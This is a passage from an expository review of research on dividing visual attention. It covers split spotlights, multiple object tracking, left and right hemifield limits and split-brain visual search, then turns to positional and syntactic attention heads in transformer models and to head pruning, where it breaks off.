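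The first experiment measured only behaviour and kept data from 27 people. Those told to split their attention did better at the two cued places than at the uncued outer places. Accuracy at the middle place was in between and did not differ reliably from either. People got 78% right at the middle place when they were supposed to attend to it and 73% when they were supposed to ignore it. Splitting predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference was not statistically reliable. These results alone don't show whether people split their attention.

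The brain recordings were clearer. Özkan and Störmer tagged neighbouring places with different flicker rates and found that the middle place got the largest boost. The pattern was the same whether people were attending to the whole stretch or trying to split their attention and ignore the middle.

The pattern was the same as when people deliberately spread their attention, so a widened region is the simpler explanation. A switching focus with blurred edges could also have produced it, because the focus might have covered part of the middle from both sides, and the overlap could have raised the middle above either target. Under both explanations, people did not split their attention cleanly.

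One possible reason is that the same neurons respond to neighbouring places. A neuron in the visual system responds to objects within a patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Woodman gives a typical width of about 5 degrees for these patches in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. When two objects fall inside the patch and the monkey attends to neither, the neuron's response is roughly the average of its responses to each, so later stages can't identify the objects. In Özkan and Störmer's display, the centres of neighbouring places were only about 3.4 degrees apart. If human neurons are similar, many of them would have covered both a place people were trying to attend to and the one they were trying to ignore. Targets on opposite sides of the screen would cause this problem much less often.

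*Sustained division of spatial attention to multiple locations within one hemifield*, a follow-up by Müller's group, reports that people can in principle split their attention within one side of the visual field, although other experiments have failed to show this. But they did worse than people in the earlier study who had watched targets on opposite sides, and the brain responses were mixed. Splitting attention within one side thus seems possible but fragile, and it may fail altogether within a single quadrant.

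### Two places, mixed answers

Even when people can process two distant places at once, they may not keep the information from each place separate. Palmer, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, studied this with pairs of stimuli that sometimes called for the same answer and sometimes for different ones. Worse performance when the answers differ shows that information from one stimulus has affected the judgement of the other, as with Eriksen and St. James's incompatible letters.

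When only one stimulus matters, people can almost completely ignore another that is far enough away. In an earlier experiment that Palmer and colleagues describe, people judged the colour of one disc and ignored another 11 degrees away. They were right 99.0% of the time when the discs required the same answer and 98.5% when they required different answers. With the discs only 1 degree apart, the figures were 98% and 80%.

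In an experiment by Bonnel and colleagues, people watched two lights, one on each side, and judged whether either had brightened for 20 milliseconds. They were about as accurate overall when they judged both lights as when they judged one. This is good evidence that they could monitor both at once, because 20 milliseconds is very little time to switch between them, but detecting a brighter light may not need much attention. When people judged both lights, they were right 82% of the time if the two lights called for the same answer and only 67% if they did not. This difference nearly disappeared when they judged one light.

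Palmer and colleagues found the same pattern in their own detection task. They also compared stimuli shown together with stimuli shown one after the other, and concluded that the mixing probably happens late, in memory or in the decision, rather than in perception. So the mixing isn't evidence against a split in early visual processing, but it suggests that two attended places don't get fully separate channels all the way to a response.

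### How far the sceptics are right

Woodman remains unconvinced that people can divide the spotlight. The review calls paying attention to several things at once an illusion. It reports that experiments have often found attention to be indivisible, except in split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. But it also reports that behavioural, electrical and imaging studies all appear to support splitting, and that the debate continues.

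Some direct evidence supports Woodman's side. Electrical recordings from people and monkeys show attention moving from one possible target to the next during visual search. This is good reason to think that people often use one moving focus, but it doesn't show that they have to. Checking candidates in turn does little harm when someone is searching for a single object, but someone who must report two digits from a brief display would miss one by attending to them in turn.

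Woodman also cites the delay in people's second response when they must respond quickly to two targets less than about 200 milliseconds apart. But the review attributes this delay to choosing two responses at once, after perception is complete. The delay fits well with Palmer and colleagues' finding of late interference, but it provides little evidence about whether people can see two places equally well.

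The case for splitting attention is strongest when the two places are far apart on opposite sides of the visual field, something between them needs to be ignored, and the display is too brief or too fast for a focus that moves 10 times a second. Neither a wide beam nor averaging over trials explains the results well under those conditions, and switching explains them only if attention moves much faster than it does in the blinking-spotlight theory. The case is weak for two places on the same side, and the best current evidence is against splitting within a single quadrant.

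## Tracking several moving objects

When a brief display has two targets, one can always object that a single focus of attention moved very quickly between them. Experimenters can make this much harder to do by adding targets and keeping them moving for several seconds. In multiple object tracking, a person sees a set of identical objects, some of which the experimenter briefly marks as targets. Then all the objects move about, and the person has to keep track of the targets. Holcombe (2023), in *Multiple Object Tracking*, uses the term for both this task and the ability it measures.

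A single wide beam of attention helps little here because targets and distractors mingle, so a beam wide enough to cover every target would also cover many distractors. Targets and distractors also look alike, so people can tell which objects are targets only by following them, either continuously or by returning to each one often enough not to confuse it with a neighbour.

### Five targets among ten objects

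The task comes from *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988). Seven students watched a screen with ten white plus signs. Between one and five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds, staying at least 0.75 degrees apart. At some point a white square replaced one of them for 83 milliseconds, and the students pressed a key if that object was a target. They had to keep their eyes on the centre, and the computer ended any trial in which their eyes moved more than 2 degrees.

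With five targets, the students caught 85.6% of the flashes on targets. Across all conditions, they missed 9.3% of these flashes and wrongly responded to a distractor on only 4.9% of trials. But they missed more flashes and responded more slowly as the number of targets grew. They may have been dividing a shared resource among the targets, or switching from one to the next. Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment that would be too fast for switching.

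### How well a single moving focus could do

To define "too fast", they had to specify how a person with a single focus would do the task. The person first notes the position of each target while it is flashing. Once the objects move, the person shifts attention to the first target's remembered position, takes the nearest object to be that target, notes its new position and goes on to the second. After the last target, the person returns to the first. The method fails when a target has moved so far since the last visit that another object is closer to the remembered position. From then on, the person is following a distractor without knowing it.

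The second experiment made such mistakes likely. Eleven people tracked four targets among eight objects. The objects moved at an average of 7.6 degrees per second and changed speed and direction every 100 to 150 milliseconds. Each target always had another object within 1.5 degrees, and the shortest route through all four targets averaged 34 degrees.

How long a round takes depends on how fast attention moves, and published estimates ranged from 4 to 33 milliseconds per degree. At the fastest of these speeds, a 34-degree round takes 136 milliseconds (34 × 4). An average object can travel about 1 degree in that time, which is more than the smallest gap between two objects. The flash came after about 3 seconds on average, enough time for about 21 rounds. If the person had a 10% chance of picking the wrong object on each visit, they would have only an 11% chance (0.9²¹) of still following the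 right one after 21 visits.

Pylyshyn and Storm didn't have to assume an error rate like that 10%. They stepped through the animations they had shown and counted how often, after a given delay, the object nearest to a target's old position was the wrong one. They then calculated or simulated several versions of the strategy:

| Version of the single-focus strategy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
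| 4 ms per degree, remembering each target's position | under 8% |
| 4 ms per degree, also projecting each target's motion forward | under 20% |
| Instant shifts, with 100 ms spent on each target | 30.6% |
| 20 ms per degree, projecting motion, with lost targets sometimes found again by luck | 39.8% |

The people in the experiment correctly reported 87.1% of the flashes on targets.

Guessing explains only part of the gap between the figures in the table and the observed 87.1%. People had three keys, for a flash on a target, on a distractor or elsewhere, so a person who had lost a target would guess right a third of the time. Adding such guesses raises the best figure in the table only to about 60%. Pylyshyn and Storm estimated that someone who tracked three of the targets in parallel and guessed about the fourth would come closer, at 78.6%. That is reliably below 87.1%, but not by much, so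 the experiment gives much better evidence that people track several targets in parallel than that they track all four.

The weakest assumption is about the speed of attention. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track*, objected that attention may not have a set speed for switching between objects. The third row of the table partly meets this objection by letting attention jump instantly, but it still has the person spend 100 milliseconds on each target, the length of the two frames needed to measure its motion. If 10 milliseconds were enough, a round would take 40 milliseconds, an average object would move only 0.3 degrees between visits, and the person would rarely pick the wrong one. If each shift took 50 milliseconds, the figure Woodman uses, a round would take 200 milliseconds and an average object could move about 1.5 degrees. So the experiment is strong evidence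 against a focus as slow as those psychologists had measured, but not against one several times faster.

### A fixed set of pointers

Pylyshyn already had a theory that predicted parallel tracking. He had proposed that the visual system has a small number of internal pointers, which he called FINSTs (from "instantiation fingers"). Each pointer attaches to an object and stays with it as it moves, without attention having to move to the object.

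A pointer in this sense works like one in a computer program. It gives access to an object but carries no information about the object's shape or colour, or about whether the object has just flashed. To learn these things, a person has to use the pointers to check the objects one at a time. On this theory, the students tracked all the targets in parallel but responded more slowly when there were more of them because they had more objects to check after the flash. Pylyshyn and Storm acknowledged that a shared resource could explain the same results and did not decide between the two explanations.

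Pylyshyn and Storm proposed that the pointers operate before attention, and they did not dispute that attention has a single focus. If they were right, a person who tracks four objects has four pointers but only one focus of attention, so tracking several objects is not evidence that the focus can split.

Later studies repeatedly found that people could track about four objects, which suggested that they have about four pointers. The first experiment fits this fairly well, since someone who tracked four of the five targets perfectly and ignored the fifth would catch 80% of the flashes, close to the 85.6% the students caught.

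### Eight slow targets or one fast one

Suppose a person has four pointers, each of which can follow an object up to a certain speed. If the number of pointers is the only limit, that top speed should be the same for one, two, three or four targets, and performance should break down only at the fifth. If people instead divide a shared resource among the targets, each added target should lower the top speed, starting with the second.

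Alvarez and Franconeri showed people 16 moving circles, of which between one and eight were targets. People adjusted the speed to find the highest at which they could follow every target for about five seconds. The 12 people included in the analysis chose a lower speed with each added target, from the second to the eighth. Going from one target to two cut the top speed by 30%, and there was no abrupt change at four targets.

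People may misjudge their own abilities, so Alvarez and Franconeri then tested them at the speeds each person had chosen. After six seconds of movement, one circle turned red, and people said whether it was a target. They were right about 94% of the time, regardless of the number of targets. With eight targets, that corresponds to keeping track of about seven, since guessing would give 50%. The researchers asked people to keep their eyes on the centre but did not record their eye movements, and glances at slow objects may have helped.

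The limit of about four therefore seems to reflect the speeds and spacings that experimenters usually chose. The top speed at which people can track objects declines smoothly as the number of objects grows. This is evidence against the idea that people have both a fixed set of pointers and a shared resource that improves each pointer's work, because the top speed should then drop abruptly once the pointers run out.

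Alvarez and Franconeri suggested that the resource determines how precisely a person can pick out each target. Attention can fit closely around a single target, but with more targets, or faster ones, each area of attention becomes coarser and begins to take in neighbouring distractors. In a second experiment, 12 people tracked four targets among eight circles that moved at 7 or 14 degrees per second. When the experimenters reduced the minimum spacing from 4.67 to 0.67 degrees, the estimated number of targets tracked fell only from 3.6 to 3.3 at the slower speed, but from 3.5 to 2.4 at the faster speed.

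They called their flexible trackers FLEXs and left open whether a person has many of them or one that moves from target to target, either of which would explain the results.

### Is crowding the only limit?

In 2010, Franconeri and two colleagues argued that spacing alone could explain all of this, without any resource. Faster objects cover more ground, so they pass close to one another more often. During each close pass, people may confuse two objects, or attention to one target may suppress attention to another. To separate the effects of speed and close passes, they shortened the trials as they raised the speed, keeping the total distance the same. Accuracy then depended mostly on distance and hardly at all on speed. If the researchers were right, people could track any number of objects that stayed far enough apart.

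Holcombe and Chen (2011), in *Exhausting attentional tracking resources with a single fast-moving object*, tested the theory by keeping the objects far apart. Six people, including the two experimenters, watched two rings centred on the point where they were looking. Each ring held two discs, always on opposite sides. The rings turned independently and occasionally reversed direction. People tracked either one disc or one in each ring, then picked out the target in a ring the computer chose.

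The spacing theory is compatible with a limit on how fast a target can move before a person loses track of it, but it implies that this limit should be the same for two well-separated targets as for one. Holcombe and Chen defined the limit as the speed at which people were right 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a single target, it was between about 1.7 and 2 revolutions per second, depending on the size of the ring. A second target lowered it by 0.46 revolutions per second on average. The drop was about the same whether the rings were 2 or 7 degrees apart, although crowding should have been worse at 2 degrees.

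To judge how much a second target impaired tracking, Holcombe and Chen compared their results with a worst case in which people track only one of the two targets and guess when asked about the other. Guesses are right 50% of the time, so a person would have to be right 86% of the time about the tracked target to average 68% overall. The predicted top speed for two targets is therefore the speed at which people score 86% with one. The measured top speed did not differ reliably from this prediction. At slower speeds people scored above 75%, the most anyone could achieve by tracking only one of the two targets, so they could follow two slow discs but hardly more than one fast disc.

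A second experiment addressed the argument about total distance by having every disc cover 3.6 revolutions, whether in six seconds at the slowest speed or in two at the fastest. Each of the two rings now had three discs, and an eye tracker caught any trial on which people looked away from the centre. The six participants managed 1.63 revolutions per second with one target and 1.14 with two. Performance with two targets was reliably worse than if they had tracked one and guessed about the other. Holcombe and Chen suggested that people were dividing the resource between two fast targets and leaving too little for either.

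The samples were small and nearly all the participants had long practice in such experiments, but every one of them had a lower top speed with two targets than with one. The spacing theory could survive only if attended objects interfered with each other over very long distances, and by about the same amount at every distance. Close passes clearly do make tracking harder, as Alvarez and Franconeri's second experiment showed, so spacing is a real limit but not the only one. (A second target cost much less when it was in the other half of the visual field.)

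Holcombe's later review, *Multiple object tracking*, describes the number of targets that people can track as "very limited". It also notes that some experimenters now keep a minimum distance between objects to avoid interference. The number depends on the objects' speed and spacing, so no single limit applies to all displays.

### Objects that take turns moving

Holcombe and Chen pointed out that their results are also consistent with a single focus of attention that visits the targets in turn. With two targets, it visits each half as often, and fast objects move further between visits. In *Distinguishing between parallel and serial accounts of multiple object tracking*, Howe, Cohen and colleagues (2010) looked for a way to tell serial from parallel tracking without relying on estimates of how fast attention moves.

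The objects in these displays moved only part of the time. In one condition they all moved and paused together, and in the other they took turns moving. A person doesn't need to check a paused target, because it stays where they last saw it. Someone with a single focus of attention should therefore do better when the objects take turns, because fewer targets need attention at any moment. If people follow each target independently, the timing should make no difference.

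People did equally well in both conditions, or better when everything moved at once, for every number of targets and every arrangement that Howe and colleagues tried. *Experimental Studies of the Attention Processing Model in Multiple Object Tracking Task* (2022) later used the same comparison and found that people tracking four targets did clearly better when everything moved at once.

The result is evidence against a focus that can skip targets that are standing still. It is weaker evidence against one that moves through all the targets in a fixed order, because such a focus would visit still targets as often as moving ones and so gain nothing when the objects took turns moving. Howe and colleagues accordingly argued specifically against a "simple serial account".

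The result is also hard to explain with a flexible shared resource. If people could quickly move the resource from paused targets to moving ones, they should have done better when the objects took turns moving. Perhaps a target keeps its share while it pauses. Holcombe and Chen similarly argue that people put the whole resource into tracking at any speed, possibly even when the targets are stationary.

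### Each target's share of attention

Behavioural experiments can show that people perform worse when they track more targets, but not how much attention each target receives. Frequency tagging, the method used in the experiments on split attention, can in principle measure this, because attending to a flickering object strengthens the brain's response to it.

Adamian and Andersen (2022), in *Attentional Enhancement of Tracked Stimuli in Early Visual Cortex Has Limited Capacity*, asked people to track two, four or six of 12 moving discs for four seconds. At the end, people saw two discs marked one after the other and said whether each was a target. The analysis covered 17 people. The comparison of brain responses for different numbers of targets used only trials where both answers were right.

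The experimenters had to vary the number of targets without changing the flicker on the screen. Two discs always flickered at 10.9 Hz, two at 13.3 Hz and the other eight at 12 Hz. One pair was always targets and the other always distractors, and any further targets came from the group of eight. This let them compare the same two pairs in every condition, on physically identical screens.

Targets produced larger responses than distractors. The difference was largest with two targets, at 34%, and shrank as people tracked more. Tracking therefore involves attention in the ordinary sense, and at an early stage of visual processing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people track objects before attention is involved, though it doesn't disprove the existence of pointers.

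If people divide a fixed amount of attention equally among n targets, each target should receive 1/n of it. An enhancement of 34% for each of two targets should then fall to 17% with four and about 11% with six. Adamian and Andersen fitted a 1/n curve to each person's average enhancement and checked whether the results deviated from it. At electrodes towards the sides of the head, which probably pick up activity from an area that responds to motion, the data were about six times more likely if the 1/n rule held than if it did not. At electrodes on the midline, the ratio was only 1.9, which is hardly evidence for the rule.

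In a separate analysis that also included trials with wrong answers, people were more likely to answer correctly when the enhancement was larger at the side electrodes, though the effect was small.

An earlier tagging study, by Störmer and colleagues in 2013, found no such decline. But it compared five targets with seven, and the 1/n rule predicts a much smaller change there (from 0.20 to 0.14) than between two targets and six (from 0.50 to 0.17). The 2013 study also displayed more objects in the seven-target condition, which could have hidden a difference.

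Like the earlier tagging experiments, these can't show whether people divide attention among the targets or switch it between them, because a single focus that spent 1/n of its time on each of n targets would produce the same pattern. The evidence for parallel tracking still comes mainly from behavioural experiments, especially those of Howe and colleagues.

### More speed, more distractors, the same attention

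Tracking also gets harder when the targets move faster or more distractors surround them. If harder targets use more of the resource, as Alvarez and Franconeri proposed, the enhancement might shrink here too. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, tested this in two experiments in which people always tracked four targets.

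The first experiment varied the speed of eight discs. The 17 people in the analysis identified all four targets on 97% of trials at 3.8 degrees per second, 90% at 7.6 and 82% at the top speed of a little over 10. The second experiment kept the speed constant and varied the number of discs. The 41 people in its analysis tracked four targets, and their accuracy fell from 86% with 8 discs to 81% with 12 and 77% with 16.

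The targets kept their advantage over the distractors in both experiments. In the first, the advantage at the side electrodes was large and did not change reliably with speed. In the second, it grew slightly as distractors were added. Adamian and colleagues had planned to analyse only the midline electrodes and added the side ones later, but the midline results led to the same conclusion.

The analysis again included only trials that people answered correctly, so it can't show what happens to attention when a person loses a target. That restriction alone doesn't explain the steady enhancement, because the 2022 comparison of two, four and six targets also excluded incorrect trials and still found a decline.

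Adamian and colleagues compare attention to glue that holds each target to its representation in the brain. Adding targets spreads the same glue more thinly. Making objects faster or adding distractors leaves the amount of glue on each target unchanged but strengthens the forces pulling at it. This changes how we should interpret the trade-off between number and speed. Someone who can follow eight slow objects but only one fast one may be giving each slow object an eighth of their attention, which is enough at that speed. The fast object doesn't draw extra attention, but the person can track it only by giving it all of their attention.

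## Separate limits for the left and right visual fields

How much an added target impairs performance depends partly on which side of the screen it is on. When a person looks straight ahead, information from the left half of the visual field goes first to the right hemisphere, and information from the right half goes to the left hemisphere. The hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a large bundle of nerve fibres. Brincat and Miller (2025) explain in *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres* that even the highest areas of the cortex keep a bias towards the opposite side of the visual field, although researchers once thought that the later stages of vision fully merged the two halves. If each hemisphere also has its own supply of attention, people should be able to track more targets when half of them are on each side.

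### Two targets on each side, or four on one

Alvarez and Cavanagh (2005), in *Independent Resources for Attentional Tracking in the Left and Right Visual Hemifields*, tested this with a screen divided into quadrants around a central cross. Each quadrant with targets held four moving discs, two of them targets. People tracked two targets on one side, four on one side, or two on each side. At the end they said whether one highlighted disc was a target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Hudson, Howe and Little (2012), in *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking*, repeated the experiment with more people.

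| Targets | Alvarez and Cavanagh (8 people) | Hudson and colleagues (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two, on one side | 92% | 86% |
| Four, two on each side | 87% | 77% |
| Four, all on one side | 66% | 60% |

After a correction for guessing, 66% with four targets corresponds to tracking about 1.3 of them, and 87% to about 3. People could therefore track roughly twice as many targets when the targets were spread across both sides.

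This result is harder to explain with a single fast-moving focus than any of the results on split attention. A sceptic could explain those by supposing that the focus moved slightly faster than anyone had measured. Extra speed can't explain this result, because the focus would have four targets to visit in both arrangements and would be equally fast in both. Alvarez and Cavanagh concluded that their finding rules out a single focus, even a fast one.

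A single focus of attention might still make more mistakes when all four targets are on one side, because neighbouring objects interfere with each other more within one side than across the midline, even at the same distance (Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh, 2012, *Anatomical Constraints on Attention*). Interference of this kind does affect tracking. In *Quadrantic deficit reveals anatomical constraints on selection*, Carlson, Alvarez and Cavanagh found that people track two targets better in separate quadrants than in the same quadrant, at the same distance apart, even if both quadrants are on the same side. Separate supplies of attention for the two hemispheres can't explain this advantage within one side. In *Hemifield-specific control of spatial attention and working memory*, Strong and Alvarez (2020) accept that the two-sided advantage is not conclusive by itself, and base their case for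 separate control on the extra drop in performance when targets cross from one side to the other.

### Speed limits with the targets far apart

Chen, Howe and Holcombe (2013) reduced the interference by keeping the objects apart. Each quadrant held two discs that circled a common centre, always 5 degrees from each other, and at most one of the two was a target. The discs covered the same distance at every speed. The experimenters measured speed limits in the same way as Holcombe and Chen. In revolutions per second, the limits were:

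| Targets | First experiment (5 people) | With an eye tracker (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two, one on each side | 2.05 | 1.89 |
| Two, both on one side | 1.59 | 1.64 |
| Four, two on each side | 1.50 | 1.72 |

People tracking two targets on one side could track two more on the other side with no reliable drop in the maximum speed they could follow. But going from one target per side to two lowered that maximum in both experiments. At the maximum speed, people did about as well as if they had tracked one target on each side and guessed about the others, though at slow speeds they could follow all four.

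Holcombe and Chen found earlier that people can follow hardly more than one fast disc. The discs in that experiment circled the point where people were looking, so they kept crossing between the left and right visual fields. When each target stays on its own side, people can apparently follow one fast disc per side.

In a third experiment, seven people tracked two targets that sometimes moved at different speeds. When one target was slow, people could track the other at a higher speed if both were on the same side, but there was no reliable benefit if they were on opposite sides. People therefore seem able to move capacity from a slow target to a fast one within a side, but not much across the midline. This may be compatible with Adamian and colleagues' finding that faster targets receive no extra attention, because their targets all moved equally fast and there was no slow target to take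 capacity from.

The samples were very small and included some of the experimenters. Still, crowding seems unlikely to explain these results, because the objects never came close to one another.

### How separate the two sides are

If the left and right visual fields had completely separate limits, people should track two targets on each side as accurately as two on one side. Alvarez and Cavanagh found only a small difference, 87% with two on each side against 92% with two on one side, which was not statistically reliable with eight people. Hudson and colleagues found a similar difference that was reliable in their larger sample, and concluded that the two sides are only partly independent.

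Holcombe (2023), in *The Hemisphere-specific Processing Linking Visual Perception to Cognition*, puts the independence higher, at 90% or more in three studies, including those of Alvarez and Cavanagh and of Chen and colleagues. The figure depends on how it is calculated. Alvarez and Cavanagh's participants scored 26 percentage points lower when tracking four targets on one side than when tracking two. Moving two of the four to the other side recovered 21 of those points, or 81%. The same calculation for Hudson and colleagues' participants gives 65%.

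Holcombe offers several reasons why some experiments may underestimate the separation. If a task is so easy that people are nearly perfect with every target on one side, spreading the targets across both sides can't help much. Some displays also let objects on opposite sides come close enough to interfere with each other. People may also be able to follow one object by deliberately concentrating on it, using a general ability that isn't tied to either side. That ability would help more with two targets than with four, which would make the tracking process look less separate between the two sides than it is.

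Another possibility is that each hemisphere can track objects on both sides, but competition between the hemispheres normally limits each one mostly to the opposite side of the visual field. Hudson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Battelli and others used magnetic pulses to disrupt a tracking area in one hemisphere. People then got worse at tracking targets on the side opposite that hemisphere, but only when there were targets on both sides. When there were targets on only one side, the undisturbed hemisphere could apparently take over.

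### Knowing which target is which

In everyday life, it's rarely enough to know that an object is one of the targets. A parent watching children at the beach also needs to know which child is which. According to one theory, people keep track of identities by attending to each target in turn, using a single process for the whole visual field. If so, spreading the targets across the left and right sides should give no advantage.

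Hudson and colleagues tested the prediction by giving the targets different colours for the first three seconds and then turning every disc black for the remaining five. At the end, people had to say whether a target of a given colour was at a given place. They still did better with two targets on each side than with four on one side, but the advantage was smaller than when they only had to tell targets from distractors.

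To explain this, Hudson and colleagues proposed two stages. Each hemisphere first separates targets from distractors, mostly on its own side, and then a shared process refreshes the identity of each target in turn. Mistakes in the shared process are equally likely in both arrangements, so they reduce the two-sided advantage. The proposal fits the data, though they devised it after seeing the results. It also fits Holcombe's description of tracking as largely "blind", meaning people often follow the right objects without knowing which is which.

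More recently, Merkel, Hopf and Schoenfeld (2024) proposed in *Location- and Object-Based Representational Mechanisms Account for Bilateral Field Advantage* that the hemispheres track in different ways. They suggest that people treat targets on the left as parts of one object and follow targets on the right as separate locations. They recorded electrical brain activity while people tracked three of six items on one side. Afterwards three items lit up, and people judged whether these were exactly the three targets. A complete match produced a distinct early brain response when people had tracked on the left but not on the right.

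The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two sides was not itself statistically reliable, and people were equally accurate on both. Nobody had to track on both sides at once, so the experiment can't show that a difference in method causes the two-sided advantage.

### Visual search after split-brain surgery

In split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum surgeons have cut to treat severe epilepsy, an experimenter can see what each hemisphere does without the other.

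Luck and colleagues (1989) asked four such patients to search for a target made of a red square and a blue square among distractors that were the same figure upside down. There were 2, 4 or 8 items, either all on one side or divided equally between the two. Shipp (2011), in *Interhemispheric integration in visual search*, reports how much each added item slowed the response:

| Group | Items on one side | Items on both sides |
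|---|---|---|
| Split-brain patients | 49.2 ms per item | 27.8 ms per item |
| Control subjects | 44.7 ms per item | 39.4 ms per item |

If each hemisphere ran its own search, it would have only half the items to check in a two-sided display, and the time per item should fall by half, from 49.2 to 24.6 milliseconds. The patients came close to that. Increasing the display from two items to eight slowed them by about 295 milliseconds when all the items were on one side, but by only 167 milliseconds when the items were divided between the two sides. The control subjects gained little from dividing the items, and their gain was not statistically reliable. With two-sided displays, the patients were therefore faster than people with intact brains.

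Items in the one-sided displays were packed twice as densely, which may have slowed the search. But the control subjects saw the same displays and slowed only a little, so density alone is unlikely to explain the patients' results.

The obvious interpretation is that an intact corpus callosum joins two potential searches into one, with a single focus that checks items on both sides. Shipp points out that cutting the callosum also leaves each hemisphere with fewer items to deal with. In an intact brain, some later visual areas respond to objects on their own side about half to two thirds as strongly as to objects on the opposite side, and the surgery removes those own-side responses. The doubling in speed may therefore come partly from less competition among items, not only from a second focus.

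The two disconnected hemispheres also differ in how well they search. According to *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients*, three patients could limit their search to the relevant part of a display only with the left hemisphere, even where the right hemisphere searched faster.

### Why intact brains gain in some searches

The control subjects' results seem to conflict with the tracking experiments, where people with intact brains benefit greatly from two-sided displays. Alvarez and colleagues thought the results might differ because tracking requires people to select several places and ignore others, while in an ordinary search any item could be the target.

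To test this, they showed people 18 placeholders and briefly marked 2 to 10 of them by turning them white. A second after the white ones turned black again, every placeholder became a letter, and people looked for a T that was always at one of the marked places. People found the T clearly faster when the marked places were split between the left and right sides. In an ordinary search, with no places to ignore, splitting the items between the sides made little difference except with ten items. It also made little difference when the relevant letters stayed white, so that people could pick them out by colour.

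A follow-up with an eye tracker found the same general pattern, but a direct comparison no longer showed a reliable difference between the two kinds of search. Making an ordinary search harder did not produce a two-sided advantage, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage.

Shipp did find a gain in ordinary search when one-sided and two-sided displays had the same density. Six people searched two-sided displays 21% faster than one-sided ones when there was a target. When there was none, they were only 5% faster, and that difference was not reliable. Shipp proposes that in an intact brain, each hemisphere first compares the items on its own side in parallel, which helps a target stand out, and a single focus then checks the likeliest items. Without a target, nothing stands out, so the focus goes through the items at the same pace in either arrangement.

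Recordings from monkeys give more direct evidence of separate control. Brincat and Miller describe experiments in which Cohen and Maunsell recorded from V4 in both hemispheres while monkeys attended to the left or the right. On each trial they calculated how closely the activity in each hemisphere matched its usual pattern for attending to the correct side. The closer the match, the better the monkey performed. The match in one hemisphere was uncorrelated with the match in the other. If a fixed supply of attention had shifted between the hemispheres from trial to trial, one match should have weakened as the other strengthened, and if the monkey's attention had risen and fallen as a whole, they should have changed together. When the monkeys attended to a feature such as orientation, however, the hemispheres rose and fell together.

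### Two limits in one person

These experiments are good evidence that people have largely separate limits for selecting and following places on the left and right, but they don't show that everything we call attention is divided this way. Holcombe notes that people attending to a colour can't limit that attention to one part of the visual field, and that nobody can do two long divisions at once, one per hemisphere. Holcombe treats tracking as a module that takes instructions from a unified mind. A person told to follow two discs on each side is carrying out one instruction, even if each hemisphere follows only two of the discs.

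The hemispheres also cooperate when a task requires it. People still track a target well when it crosses the midline. As it crosses, the electrical signature of attention moves from one hemisphere to the other. Brincat and Miller describe this as an active handover, in which the receiving hemisphere anticipates the target.

Even split-brain surgery may not divide attention completely. Before the search experiment, Gazzaniga (1987) concluded in a review, *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*, that the patients' hemispheres share almost no perceptual information but that their attentional system "remains largely integrated". Luck and colleagues reconciled this with their own results by proposing that visual search uses a different system from the one that directs attention to a cued place.

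*Split brain* reports that patients with a completely severed corpus callosum knew when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could say so or respond with either hand. The study concludes that the surgery splits visual perception without creating two independent conscious perceivers. If that is right, one conscious person can run two searches at the same time, and whether that person has one attention or two depends on whether we count searches or perceivers.

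## Positional and syntactic heads, and how many heads a model needs

A transformer's designers fix its number of heads, which is the number of sets of attention weights the model computes for each position. This makes attentions look easier to count in a transformer than in a split-brain patient, but two heads might do the same job, and a third might do almost nothing. To find out what the heads do, researchers have looked at where individual heads put their weight, and have removed heads to see what the model can no longer do.

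### Heads that attend to a neighbour

The simplest role for a head is attending to a fixed relative position. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. In "Mary met John yesterday", it attends from "John" to "met" and from "yesterday" to "John". This gives each position information about the token before it, which induction heads in later layers use.

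Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, searched for such heads in BERT, a 144-head model that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in hidden words rather than continuing a text, so its heads can attend to words on either side. On average over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the early layers spread their weight so widely that no word got more than about 10%.

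In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied models that translate from English. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. These heads were also sharply focused, with an average largest weight above 0.8. Like a spotlight, a positional head selects by location rather than by kind of object, but the content of the text has little effect on which location it selects.

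### Heads that follow grammar

Other heads link grammatically related words. Clark and colleagues tested BERT on newspaper text already labeled with these relations. For each word, they took the word given the most attention weight as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away, using the best distance for each relation. An article often stands right before its noun, so a purely positional head would get many articles right without tracking grammar.

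| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The best head for direct objects was right more than twice as often as the rule, so it can't be merely positional. The tiny lead for nouns that modify nouns means nothing, since each figure is the score of the best of 144 heads. No single head did well at grammar as a whole. A small classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on the attention weights of all the heads, together with information about the words, got 77% of all relations right.

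Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic if it beat the fixed-distance rule by at least 10%. In a model trained to translate film subtitles into Russian, one head attended from objects to their verbs 84% of the time, against 46% for the rule. The best head for attending from verbs to their subjects did so 77% of the time in that model, but only 45% in a model trained on other text. Voita and colleagues suspect that the training text explains this difference, because subtitles contain far more first- and second-person sentences (53%, against 9% in the other data), which makes the subject more important for choosing the Russian verb form.

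In every model, one first-layer head played a third role, tending to point to the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitle model, this head pointed to the rarest word 66% of the time when that word was fairly uncommon.

### Removing heads

A head's weights show where it attends, but not whether the model needs the result. Voita and colleagues tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate, *g*, which could close to 0 or open to 1. They then trained the finished model further to minimise

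translation error + λ × (expected number of open gates)
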